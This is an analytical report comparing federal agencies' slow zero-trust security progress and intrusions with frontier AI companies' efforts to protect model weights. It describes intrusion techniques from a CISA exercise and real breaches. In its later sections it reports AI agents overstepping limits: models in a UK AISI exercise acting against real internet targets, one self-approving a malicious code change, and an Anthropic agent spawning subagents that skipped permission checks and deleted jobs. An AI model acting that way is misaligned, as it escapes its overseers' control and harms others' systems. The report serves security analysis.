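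The evidence that losing staff hurt audit results is strongest at the CFPB, where auditors could compare the program before and after its contractors left. HHS began a reorganization in March 2025 that made it harder for the department to show auditors that it had done its security work. Its leaders also halted work on related policies, and HHS blamed this for some of the findings. OPM was also losing staff when its rating fell.

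However, recent staff losses cannot explain the longer delay. HHS had already received five "Not Effective" ratings before fiscal 2025, VA's problems date back to at least 2019, and OMB's zero-trust deadline passed in September 2024. Agencies may well have been short of specialists throughout, but the auditors found that HHS had not assessed its workforce's skills as its own procedures required. Without that assessment, it is hard to tell how much of the delay better staffing would have prevented.

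These audits give less direct support to funding as an explanation. Officials have an interest in citing it, and GAO's summary does not compare better-funded agencies with others. The best evidence is that the detection tools CISA bought for agencies spread quickly, which suggests that money helps when an agency can buy and install a product. It would do less for some of the items GAO found missing, such as a written list of responsibilities. The CFPB's monitoring contract ended because the government used its right to end it early, not simply because the money ran out.

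HHS relies the most on its federated structure to explain its audit results. Some evidence supports that explanation. According to ExecutiveGov, officials at agencies that improved in fiscal 2022 partly credited centralized policies and committed leaders. But central control is not enough. At VA, many of the same weaknesses returned year after year, even though the inspector general addressed 18 of the 19 recommendations to one official, the assistant secretary for information technology. Federated agencies can also do well. The Transportation Department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration and several other large agencies, satisfied GAO on both zero-trust planning and cloud security.

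Several agencies told GAO that a lack of guidance had slowed their use of CISA's network and data tools. GAO recommended that CISA provide that guidance, and Homeland Security agreed. In September 2026, GAO also asked OMB to issue updated rules and a timeline for securing networked devices such as sensors and building controls. OMB did not respond to GAO's draft. A lack of guidance is a weaker excuse for incomplete zero-trust plans, because five agencies had addressed the same instructions.

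Old systems were an obstacle at both VA and the CFPB. VA's auditors wrote that many of its legacy systems had been obsolete for several years and were hard to update to meet current security requirements. But an agency can list an old system, record its zero-trust maturity and name the person responsible for it without replacing it. Nine of the 22 agencies GAO reviewed had not fully recorded the maturity of their most important systems.

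## Intrusions and attack exercises at agencies after the 2021 order

GAO and the inspectors general mostly examined how agencies plan and manage their security. Attacks are a harder test of whether the controls work. CISA stages some as exercises, and real hackers have broken into many agencies since Biden signed the 2021 order.

### CISA's exercise at a civilian agency

In early 2023, testers from CISA broke into a large civilian agency without warning its security staff. They spent about five months imitating foreign government hackers, then three months helping the agency improve its defenses. CISA published an account in July 2024 without naming the agency.

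The testers got in twice, first through a known flaw in a public-facing web server that the agency had left unpatched for three months. From that server they reached a group of machines running Solaris, an operating system for large servers. The machines had no central login and mostly shared the same local accounts, so the weak password of one neglected administrator account let the testers into many of them, including high-value assets. A second password later gave them control of the whole group.

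The testers still could not enter the agency's Windows network because they had no login for it. They sent phishing messages to employees who dealt with the public, and one employee ran a malicious program. From that employee's workstation, the testers found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Nobody had changed the passwords of two privileged accounts in more than eight years. The testers then took over the entire Windows network and afterward reached a machine at a partner organization.

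When CISA announced itself after five months, the agency's security center did not appear to be investigating the intrusion, although other staff had seen signs of it. CISA had told a few trusted contacts about the unpatched server soon after breaking in, but the agency took more than two weeks to patch it and never investigated thoroughly. System administrators also spent weeks looking into odd behavior on the Solaris machines without the security center's knowledge.

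| Control | State of the control | Effect on the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint detection | Installed, but staff did not always review its alerts | Stopped several of their programs, but not the intrusion |
| Central identity management | Installed, but did not cover some powerful accounts | Blocked two common ways of reusing stolen credentials |
| Divided network | Largely missing | Could reach almost any machine from an internal server |
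| Extra protection for high-value assets | None noticeable | Reached several of these assets |
| Logging | Incomplete, with some logs kept for only 60 to 90 days | Left traces that staff had trouble piecing together |

The identity system is the best evidence from the exercise that zero-trust controls can work. The testers had to work around it, using accounts the agency had never enrolled and taking over the sessions of people who had already logged in.

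Smart cards for employees would have helped less. The testers gained initial access when the employee launched the program, without needing a password. The most useful passwords they found belonged to *service accounts*, which programs use to log in to other programs and which cannot use smart cards.

The lack of network segmentation was the most damaging weakness, and OMB's 2022 strategy might not have fixed it, because the strategy required agencies only to plan and begin the work. The exercise took place more than a year before the strategy's deadline, so it does not show how well a finished program would have performed.

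After five months, logs kept for 90 days no longer cover the first two months, when the testers broke in. In a real attack, investigators would have lacked records of the break-in. Both OMB's 2021 rules and the looser minimum it set in 2026 would have preserved them.

The agency also had trouble investigating machines it needed for daily work. It had no procedure for taking a server offline to copy evidence without disrupting operations. After the exercise, it rebuilt some clusters of servers from scratch and removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts.

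### Controls in four real intrusions

The table shows how three kinds of control affected the outcome of four intrusions.

| Intrusion | Strong login | Limits on access | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and Commerce email, 2023 | Irrelevant, because the hackers forged proof of a login | Irrelevant, because they could pose as any user | Present at State and decisive |
| Treasury, 2024 | Bypassed with a supplier's key | Probably too loose for a support tool | The supplier raised the alarm |
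| Pentagon personnel records, 2025 to 2026 | Unclear | Apparently weak | Missed the access for about nine months |
| Homeland Security network, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Present, but staff dismissed the alarm twice |

### The email theft of 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers read email at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the hackers to China. They had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign digital tokens, which prove to a mail server that a user has logged in. With the key, they could make their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for government and business accounts too. The hackers could therefore open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's cloud email service.

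The attackers did not need to steal a password or defeat a smart card. They attacked the process that decides who gets access, a kind of attack that Rose and colleagues had listed among the threats that zero trust does not remove.

State's monitoring exposed the theft. The department had paid for a premium Microsoft license that included a log of mailbox access, and its staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to search the log for unusual activity. State noticed anomalies on 15 June, and the rule raised several alerts the next day. Although the rule had produced false alarms before and this activity could have been normal, staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft had not detected the theft on its own, and its investigation then identified the other 21 organizations.

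Supporters of zero trust can fairly claim this as a success. State did not assume that everyone with a valid token was a legitimate user, so it caught intruders its supplier had missed. If it had trusted the tokens, the hackers might have kept reading mail at all 22 organizations.

However, State could not have prevented the theft, and it discovered the intrusion late. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from State alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft. The company had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so, and by March 2024 it still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

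The case therefore supports the logging requirements much better than the login requirements. It also weakens the argument for moving old systems to the cloud, because the agency then risks its supplier losing a key. The move may still be worthwhile if the supplier maintains its servers better than the agency did.

State's discovery also depended on security logs that it had paid extra for and that another agency might not have bought. The board recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs at no extra charge, and CISA asked software makers to do the same after its exercise.

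### The Treasury intrusion of 2024

On 8 December 2024, the software company BeyondTrust told the Treasury Department that a hacker had obtained a key securing a cloud service used to give Treasury's staff remote technical support. The hacker used the key to override the service's protections, enter employees' workstations and open some unclassified documents. Treasury told Congress that a hacker sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible, according to Fortune's *Treasury Department says a China state-sponsored cyberattack gained access to workstations* (2024).

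A supplier had again lost a key that could be used to bypass the customer's login rules. But Treasury had more control than State had over Microsoft's tokens, because it could limit what the support service could do on its machines. Technicians need powerful access to a workstation only while they are helping someone. Under strict least privilege, the workstation would block support connections unless its user had just asked for help.

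That rule would have to run on Treasury's own systems. If it ran inside BeyondTrust's service, a hacker who could override the service's protections might override the rule too.

### The Pentagon and Homeland Security in 2026

The largest federal data breach disclosed in 2026 may be the one at the Defense Manpower Data Center, which holds more than 60 million personnel records. A defense official said in ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026) that a small number of unauthorized users had access to one of the center's systems between October 2025 and July 2026. The exposed records covered 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died, and included Social Security numbers and job details. The official said there was no evidence so far that anyone had misused the data.

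The information was unencrypted, according to eSecurity Planet's *Pentagon Data Breach Exposes 3 Million People* (2026). Ozment's 2015 objection to treating the lack of encryption as the decisive failure in the OPM breach may apply here too. The official said the center fixed a "vulnerability" when it discovered the access. If the flaw let people retrieve records through the system's normal functions, the system would have decrypted the records for them.

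Limits on how many records one user can retrieve might have helped more. An alarm for bulk downloads might have too, unless the users collected the records slowly over the nine months. The Defense Department had not missed its own deadline for reaching its zero-trust target, which is September 2027.

Department of Homeland Security staff noticed suspicious activity on the Homeland Security Information Network around mid-to-late May 2026. They twice ruled it a false positive before confirming a breach, according to DiMolfetta's *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (2026).

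State's staff also had reasons to dismiss their alarm. The two departments differed in how they handled a doubtful alert. Measures of logging maturity can easily fail to reflect this difference, because an agency gets credit for collecting and analyzing records even if someone later misreads the result. Dismissing an alert is not always careless, since an agency that fully investigated every false alarm would have little time for real ones.

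GAO is examining this breach and others at the department. DiMolfetta's *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (2026) cites a person familiar with the review who said GAO is expected to criticize the department for telling Congress late.

In August 2026, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives investigated a "major" incident after a ransomware group claimed to have attacked it. The bureau said the affected system was isolated from its wider network and from its online forms service, according to DiMolfetta's *ATF investigating ‘major’ cyber incident after ransomware group claim* (2026). If the system was already separate when the attackers arrived, this may be another case of network segmentation protecting an agency's other systems, but staff may instead have disconnected it in response to the attack. The bureau had not disclosed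 whether the attackers stole any data.

### Faster attacks with AI

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that hackers were attacking agencies with *agentic offensive frameworks*, tools whose AI agents carry out stages of an intrusion with little human direction. CISA had responded to "numerous" such incidents at civilian agencies and elsewhere but would not say how many agencies were affected, as Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

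Some of these intrusions may prove more serious than the Pentagon breach. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used one of the tools, Artex, to enter several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. An earlier report, DiMolfetta's *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026), described a breach of an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and cited a person familiar with the breach who said it had not affected classified systems. The FBI was also investigating an apparent hack of its national crime database, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026). Officials have not published enough about any of these cases to judge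 which controls failed.

CISA says the tools use familiar tactics at greater speed and against more targets. Its recommended defenses include phishing-resistant logins, least privilege, divided networks and central logs, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026). All four were already in OMB's 2022 strategy or the logging rules it told agencies to follow.

Agencies have to use these defenses differently against fast attacks, which may be over before an agency reviews its alerts the next morning. Greig reported that Canadian officials handled cases in which hackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. In the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft took ten days after State's call to discover that the hackers were using forged tokens.

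The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) therefore advises organizations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and to have staff review the action afterward. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) This would reduce the delays that hurt Homeland Security, but it makes false alarms more harmful. If an automatic rule wrongly cuts off a payroll server, employees may not get paid. Agencies with old systems that many programs depend on will have the most trouble deciding which systems software may disconnect.

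The FBI also warns that these attacks quickly combine several minor weaknesses to take control of a network. CISA's testers had done the same by hand in 2023, using an old password file, accounts missing from the identity system and an unsegmented network. An agency that fixes its flaws in order of severity might leave all three for last. The FBI recommends starting with weaknesses on a path to critical systems. It also recommends replacing programs' permanent credentials with short-lived ones limited to a single task, which would have made the eight-year-old passwords useless.

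### Whether zero trust reduces harm

These cases give good reason to expect that some zero-trust controls, especially monitoring and network segmentation, reduce harm, but they do not show by how much. Measuring the effect would require comparing agencies that had the controls with similar agencies that did not.

The public record allows only a crude comparison of breaches with zero-trust planning. Greig lists Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture among the civilian departments that had recently disclosed breaches. Of the four, only Transportation was among the five of 22 agencies that GAO found had addressed all the zero-trust guidance in their plans. One in four is close to five in 22, so breached agencies were about as likely as others to have complete plans. But four departments are far too few for a conclusion, and GAO reviewed plans rather than working defenses. A breach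 at a well-protected agency may also do less damage, which a list of breached agencies doesn't show.

In August 2026 the FBI said that a Chinese group had targeted NASA, the National Institutes of Health, HHS and the Justice Department, among others, according to ABC News' *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted government agencies, hospitals and military* (2026). If investigators published how far the group got at each agency, including any it failed to enter, and which security controls it encountered, researchers could compare agencies that had faced the same attacker. Agencies rarely publicize failed attacks, partly because they may not have noticed them.

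Better monitoring can make security look worse. Suppose hackers enter an agency 20 times in one year and its staff detect eight of the intrusions. The next year, with better logs, the staff detect 12 of 15. Reported incidents rise by half, although actual intrusions fall by a quarter.

Changes in the attackers can also hide the effect of a control. If dividing networks halves the damage from each intrusion while AI tools triple the number of intrusions, total damage rises by 50 percent instead of tripling. Anyone who compared only the totals before and after would conclude that the control had failed.

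Exercises avoid some of these problems because the testers know exactly what they did and what the defenders missed. CISA also reported that during the three months of joint work, the agency's staff responded measurably faster to known techniques and detected some they had previously missed. This is weak evidence about zero trust because the staff knew by then that testers were in the network, and CISA was coaching them. The improvement came largely from better use of logs and alerts rather than from a new network design.

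One exercise cannot represent all agencies, and published exercises differ in how CISA chose the target. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise that a critical infrastructure organization had requested. Organizations that volunteer may be either more confident or more worried about their defenses than others.

CISA could run a stronger test with powers it already has. It could send testers without notice to a group of agencies that plan to divide their networks, choose at random which agencies do the work first, and repeat the attack a year later. If the testers reached fewer high-value assets at the agencies that had finished than at the others, that would be good evidence that the work had helped. The 2023 exercise took eight months at one agency, so this trial would need many more testers. AsiaOne reported that CISA has been losing staff to job cuts and has not had a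 Senate-confirmed leader in nearly two years.

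## What the federal record predicts for frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, have much the same problem as federal agencies. They must strengthen systems that customers and staff use every day, while foreign governments' hackers look for a way in. Researchers who write about AI security borrow federal standards, including CISA's zero-trust stages and NIST's security controls. Comparing the agencies' delays with the companies' prospects goes beyond borrowing standards. The comparison, like any prediction based on it, is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence.

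### What the companies have to protect

A frontier AI company's most important asset is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The research organization RAND (2024) explained why in a report on protecting them. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power and data, and published estimates put the cost at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and, at 2024 prices, could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief can also ignore the company's restrictions, and the company cannot get the weights back.

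A company cannot simply lock the weights away, because customers expect to use the model at any hour and the machines serving them need access to the weights. Researchers also need access to adjust and study the model. RAND considered five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public-facing service, and copies that run on another organization's premises.

Shutting these systems down would cut off customers and revenue, much as turning off OPM's support systems would have left retirees unpaid. But an AI company has options that OPM lacked. It can replace a model with an older one, or pause a training run and resume from a saved copy, although pausing would leave expensive chips idle while competitors kept working.

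### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system could probably stop. For the first four levels, they also specified a stage of CISA's zero-trust model.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | CISA stage | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Traditional | Multifactor login |
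| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Initial | Weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Advanced | Staff reach weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Optimal | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Optimal, carried over from SL4 | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

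At SL4, a company can no longer rely on software alone for critical protections and may have to change how it sets up its data centers. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* said that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It predicted that some measures would take years, and advised companies that needed to move up several levels quickly to start those measures early. OMB's zero-trust strategy, by contrast, left most of the difficult engineering until its final deadline.

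The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company could therefore adopt every SL4 measure and still fail to stop the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from the leading AI companies, is developing a standard for the top level, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as a set of additions to NIST's catalog of controls. They started with secure buildings, special chips and other measures that companies cannot retrofit at short notice. By 2028 or 2029, they want companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

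IFP, a policy institute, has proposed a national "sprint" toward SL5. OMB's Sprint of 2015 probably worked so quickly because agencies had already done the groundwork. Few companies can have done the equivalent work for SL5, which includes constructing new buildings.

### What the companies have promised

Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because the company publishes an unusual amount about its security plans and failures. Its competitors may have the same problems and disclose less.

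Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, but Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 alone. The company argues that if one careful company stopped to build better protections, the least careful ones would set the pace. The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

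Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027 and to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. However, it believes its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its examples do not include the July security goal.

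OpenAI has made a narrower commitment. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI's policy requires additional safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never releases them. The essay describes the details of those safeguards as vague or missing.

The same author judged that frontier AI companies' security was broadly equivalent to SL3 in 2026. That may be slightly generous to Anthropic, because SL3 covers insiders and Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its current security standard in May 2025. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the standard also excludes state hackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could stop such attackers.

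Another critic argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that model weights can be no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, posted a response. The critic's argument is sound wherever a cloud provider's staff could read the weights, but it does not show how secure any particular provider is. Chips that encrypt data so that the host computer cannot read it would weaken the argument. Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips only partly do this, and that the chipmakers' security claims do not cover physical attacks.

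### Which federal problems have appeared

**Entry through suppliers** is the federal problem with the clearest parallel at frontier AI companies. An outsider who gains a supplier's access can get in without defeating the customer's own defenses, as X2 did at OPM. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The model was accessible for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Separate protections kept the contractors from copying the model, and nobody obtained the weights.

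Anthropic also made mistakes in managing its suppliers. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors exchanged 133 million messages with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. A later review of stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged a separate case in which a supplier's misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach the internet and enter real computer systems.

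**Incomplete inventories** leave assets unprotected because nobody is responsible for them. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it planned to build a full software inventory through automated scanning. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies also list every model they use internally, including research versions without safeguards. Anthropic published a list of its models in February 2026, but according to the essay, it seemed to group variants under one name.

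The eleven months of unfiltered messages suggest that a company can lose track of where its protections apply. The speaker in the talk *Security* said that AI developers sometimes still store model weights on researchers' laptops. This evidence is weaker than the federal evidence because no auditor has published a check of a company's inventory against its network.

Having to secure two environments at once drained OPM's budget. AI companies are only beginning to face this problem. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the company postponed part of its work on a prototype isolated network from May to September 2026 to concentrate on its existing systems. It broadly completed the prototype, except for physical security, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

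OPM, by contrast, went ahead with a new environment before planning how to move its systems there. But Anthropic will also have to maintain old and new environments at the same time, perhaps permanently. Under the SL5 draft, a company would keep its most sensitive weights in small enclaves inside a larger isolated network and would have to run any product that customers reach over the internet elsewhere.

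Doing the easy work first can produce a high score while the most dangerous gap stays open. There is no public evidence that AI companies have done this, but Anthropic's July goal would permit it, because a company can complete a strong majority of its improvements and leave out the hardest. Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link. RAND's researchers similarly wrote that spending more on one kind of defense does not make up for a gap in another.

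**Self-assessments that exceed outside ratings** have appeared in a related field. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument and did not test how well Anthropic protects its model weights. In an updated review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise its public report. If Anthropic did, it responded better than VA, which rejected all 19 of its auditors' recommendations.

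Anthropic describes the security of its model weights in fairly unflattering terms, so there is little sign that it inflated its self-assessment. But outsiders have less access to the company than inspectors general have to federal agencies. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust that helps oversee the company could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

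There is no documented case of an AI company losing security progress because staff left. It could happen, though, as it did at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where monitoring stopped after the people who ran it left. Anthropic's known retreats on security have so far been policy changes, such as excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it commits to defend against.

### Why AI companies might do better

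Frontier AI companies have no 60-year-old mainframes, and their programs can already use modern logins and encryption. But the companies still accumulate old instructions that nobody has reviewed. At Anthropic, such instructions led an AI agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Fixing this kind of mistake is much easier than rewriting a payroll system in a new language.

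Frontier AI companies are also far richer than the agencies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026, while OPM estimated the first two phases of its rebuilding project at $93 million. Agencies made their fastest progress when CISA could buy a product for them, and an AI company can buy such products immediately. But money cannot speed up everything. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers need years to develop security features, so companies need to request them while the chips are still being designed.

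Central control should also help, because a chief executive can order every team to use one login system, which OPM's chief information officer could not do. Cloud services can list what is running and record who used it.

The strongest argument against applying the federal record to frontier AI companies is that a company may have less to guard. Each of OPM's background files was valuable on its own, but a small piece of a model is of little use. RAND expected the size of the weights, which can reach terabytes, to make theft easier to notice or prevent.

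A hypothetical model has 2 terabytes of weights, and its public service produces a million tokens per second. At about 4 bytes per token, the service must be able to send out 4 megabytes per second. The table shows how long an intruder would need to copy the weights using all of that bandwidth, and how much longer it would take if the company divided the service into 100 separate groups of machines.

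| What the intruder controls | Allowed rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole service | 4 megabytes per second | About 6 days |
| One group out of 100 | 40 kilobytes per second | About 579 days |

X2 was in OPM's network for 343 days before staff noticed, and the second theft would have taken longer than that. Dividing the network therefore makes a limit on outgoing data much more effective. The example assumes that the intruder cannot compress the weights or get around the limit. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits, and some thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use.

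AI companies also have secrets other than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes the techniques that companies use to improve their models. These techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation, so a limit on outgoing data would do little to protect them.

### Google's move to zero trust

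Google is a good test of the optimistic case because in 2010 it was a rich, young company that had some of the world's best engineers and ran its own infrastructure. In January of that year, it disclosed that attackers operating from China had stolen its intellectual property in a campaign that also hit at least 20 other organizations (Ellis 2019, *9 Years After*).

That year Google began BeyondCorp, a project to move its own staff to zero trust. Even Google had an incomplete inventory of its services. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* reports that the move required a close look at network traffic and turned up services the company had thought were long out of use.

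Google's engineers published the first paper on BeyondCorp more than four years after the project began, judging by the dates in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019). On an archived page, Google refers to eight years of building zero-trust networks and says most of its employees used BeyondCorp every day. Google did not give a completion date. In CISO Platform's *Lessons from Our Zero Trust Journey*, a Google employee wrote that a smooth and secure system had taken many people years of hard work.

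Google's experience supports the optimists' view that a company can replace its old design, but not that it can do so quickly. Google took eight years, three times as long as OMB gave federal agencies. It also now sells BeyondCorp, so it has a reason to present the project as a success. But Google had to invent much of the approach, and a company starting today can buy finished products and hire people who have done it before. An AI company could also start with the few systems that hold model weights, while BeyondCorp covered ordinary employee access across the whole company.

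### Why AI companies might do worse

AI companies are growing while they try to secure themselves. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects new computing capacity at providers with uneven security to give attackers more ways in. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers as it prepared to build more of its own. A company can build strong protections into new data centers from the start, but one in a hurry for capacity may have to add them later.

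Research habits are another obstacle. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Restrictions that slow researchers down may also drive some of them to competitors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore urges companies to ask staff how new security rules would affect their work.

AI companies may also face stronger attackers than most agencies do. The SL5 draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, which is much more than OPM's intruders needed. Theft also becomes more attractive as companies block other ways of copying a model, such as training a rival model on its answers.

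Finally, a company's own models could act as insiders, a threat with no equivalent in the OPM case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models whose safeguards were off. In ten runs, models took unauthorized action against real targets on the internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change. These runs give companies a reason to check their AI agents' requests as strictly as their employees', although they don't show that models could escape from a company's network, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

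### What the dates can predict

OMB's zero-trust strategy gave agencies 32 months, from January 2022 to September 2024, to meet its goals. In August 2026, 23 months after the deadline, 17 of 22 agencies still had gaps in the planning that GAO checked.

| Effort | Time | Result or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Federal zero-trust strategy | 32 months allowed | Reach an early stage of zero trust |
| The same strategy, when GAO checked | 55 months after it began | Five of 22 agencies had addressed all the guidance |
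| BeyondCorp | About eight years | Most Google employees used it |
| Anthropic's security improvements | At least 14 months, from May 2026 or earlier to July 2027 | A strong majority of a list |
| SL5 Task Force | 21 to 45 months from its March 2026 draft | Companies able to move to SL5 within six months |

Applying the agencies' record directly to a company would produce a badly wrong forecast, for several reasons. A company that began in March 2026 and followed the agencies' timetable would have a deadline of November 2028, and the forecast would give it a 77 percent chance (17 of 22) of still having gaps in October 2030.

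GAO examined plans rather than working defenses. The 17 agencies had very different gaps, and GAO did not record when the other five had finished, so the figures do not show how long the work takes or how it is spread over time. They also describe agencies with different missions and old systems, under rules their leaders did not choose. A sample of agencies cannot give the probability for a company that differs from all of them in money, age and structure.

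OMB asked agencies for an early stage of zero-trust maturity, while RAND's SL4 calls for the top stage of CISA's model plus special hardware. Companies aiming for SL4 could therefore take longer than the agencies, even if they are better at every individual task.

Agencies with little money and a company with plenty both needed years to change how everyone accesses their systems. These dates support the modest conclusion that an AI company promising the same change in about a year should explain which parts it has already finished or left out.

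### The White House Accord

Six companies will soon provide some early evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed on dates. The table is based on a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and the fuller list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

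| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

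The companies could do all of this without changing how they protect their weights. According to Reuters, the White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." That concerns what models do, and the published commitments do not mention theft. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The Accord also lacks the yearly evaluation that FISMA requires of agencies.

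Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules. But the question is fair, because inspectors general work under a law and a shared set of metrics, while the AI companies will choose their own auditors.

### Predictions that could be checked

The probabilities in this table are rough judgments based on the comparison, not calculations from the federal figures.

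| Prediction | Check on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least five of the six companies will have hired an outside auditor on time | 31 January 2027 | 85% |
| At least three of the six will have published an auditor's findings on whether their controls work | 31 December 2027 | 15% |
| Anthropic will report meeting its July security goal, or coming close, with isolated networks or physical security still unfinished | 31 July 2027 | 65% |
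| An outside assessor will have publicly confirmed that one of the six meets SL4 | 31 December 2027 | 5% |
| Most disclosed cases of outsiders reaching the six companies' unreleased models during 2027 will involve a supplier or contractor | 31 December 2027 | 65% |
| The first detailed outside audit of a company's weight security will find an incomplete inventory | When an auditor publishes one | 75% |

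The first two predictions follow from the agencies' record. Twenty of 22 had fully developed zero-trust plans, but far fewer had assessed their most important systems. Hiring an auditor is closer to writing a plan than to assessing systems. If three or more companies publish detailed findings in 2027, the Accord will have worked better than this comparison suggests.

The prediction about inventories is the best test of the optimistic case. A young company with central control and cloud-based systems should know what it has. If an auditor found that it had a complete list of models, copies and accounts, that would be good evidence that the federal experience does not apply. The prediction about suppliers is harder to judge because companies choose what to disclose and may be more willing to report a contractor's mistake than their own.

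If a company loses a quarter of its security staff within a year, its next outside assessment should find controls that have stopped working or that nobody can document. Outsiders could check this prediction only if the company published both its staffing figures and the assessment, and the Accord's published commitments don't require it to publish either.
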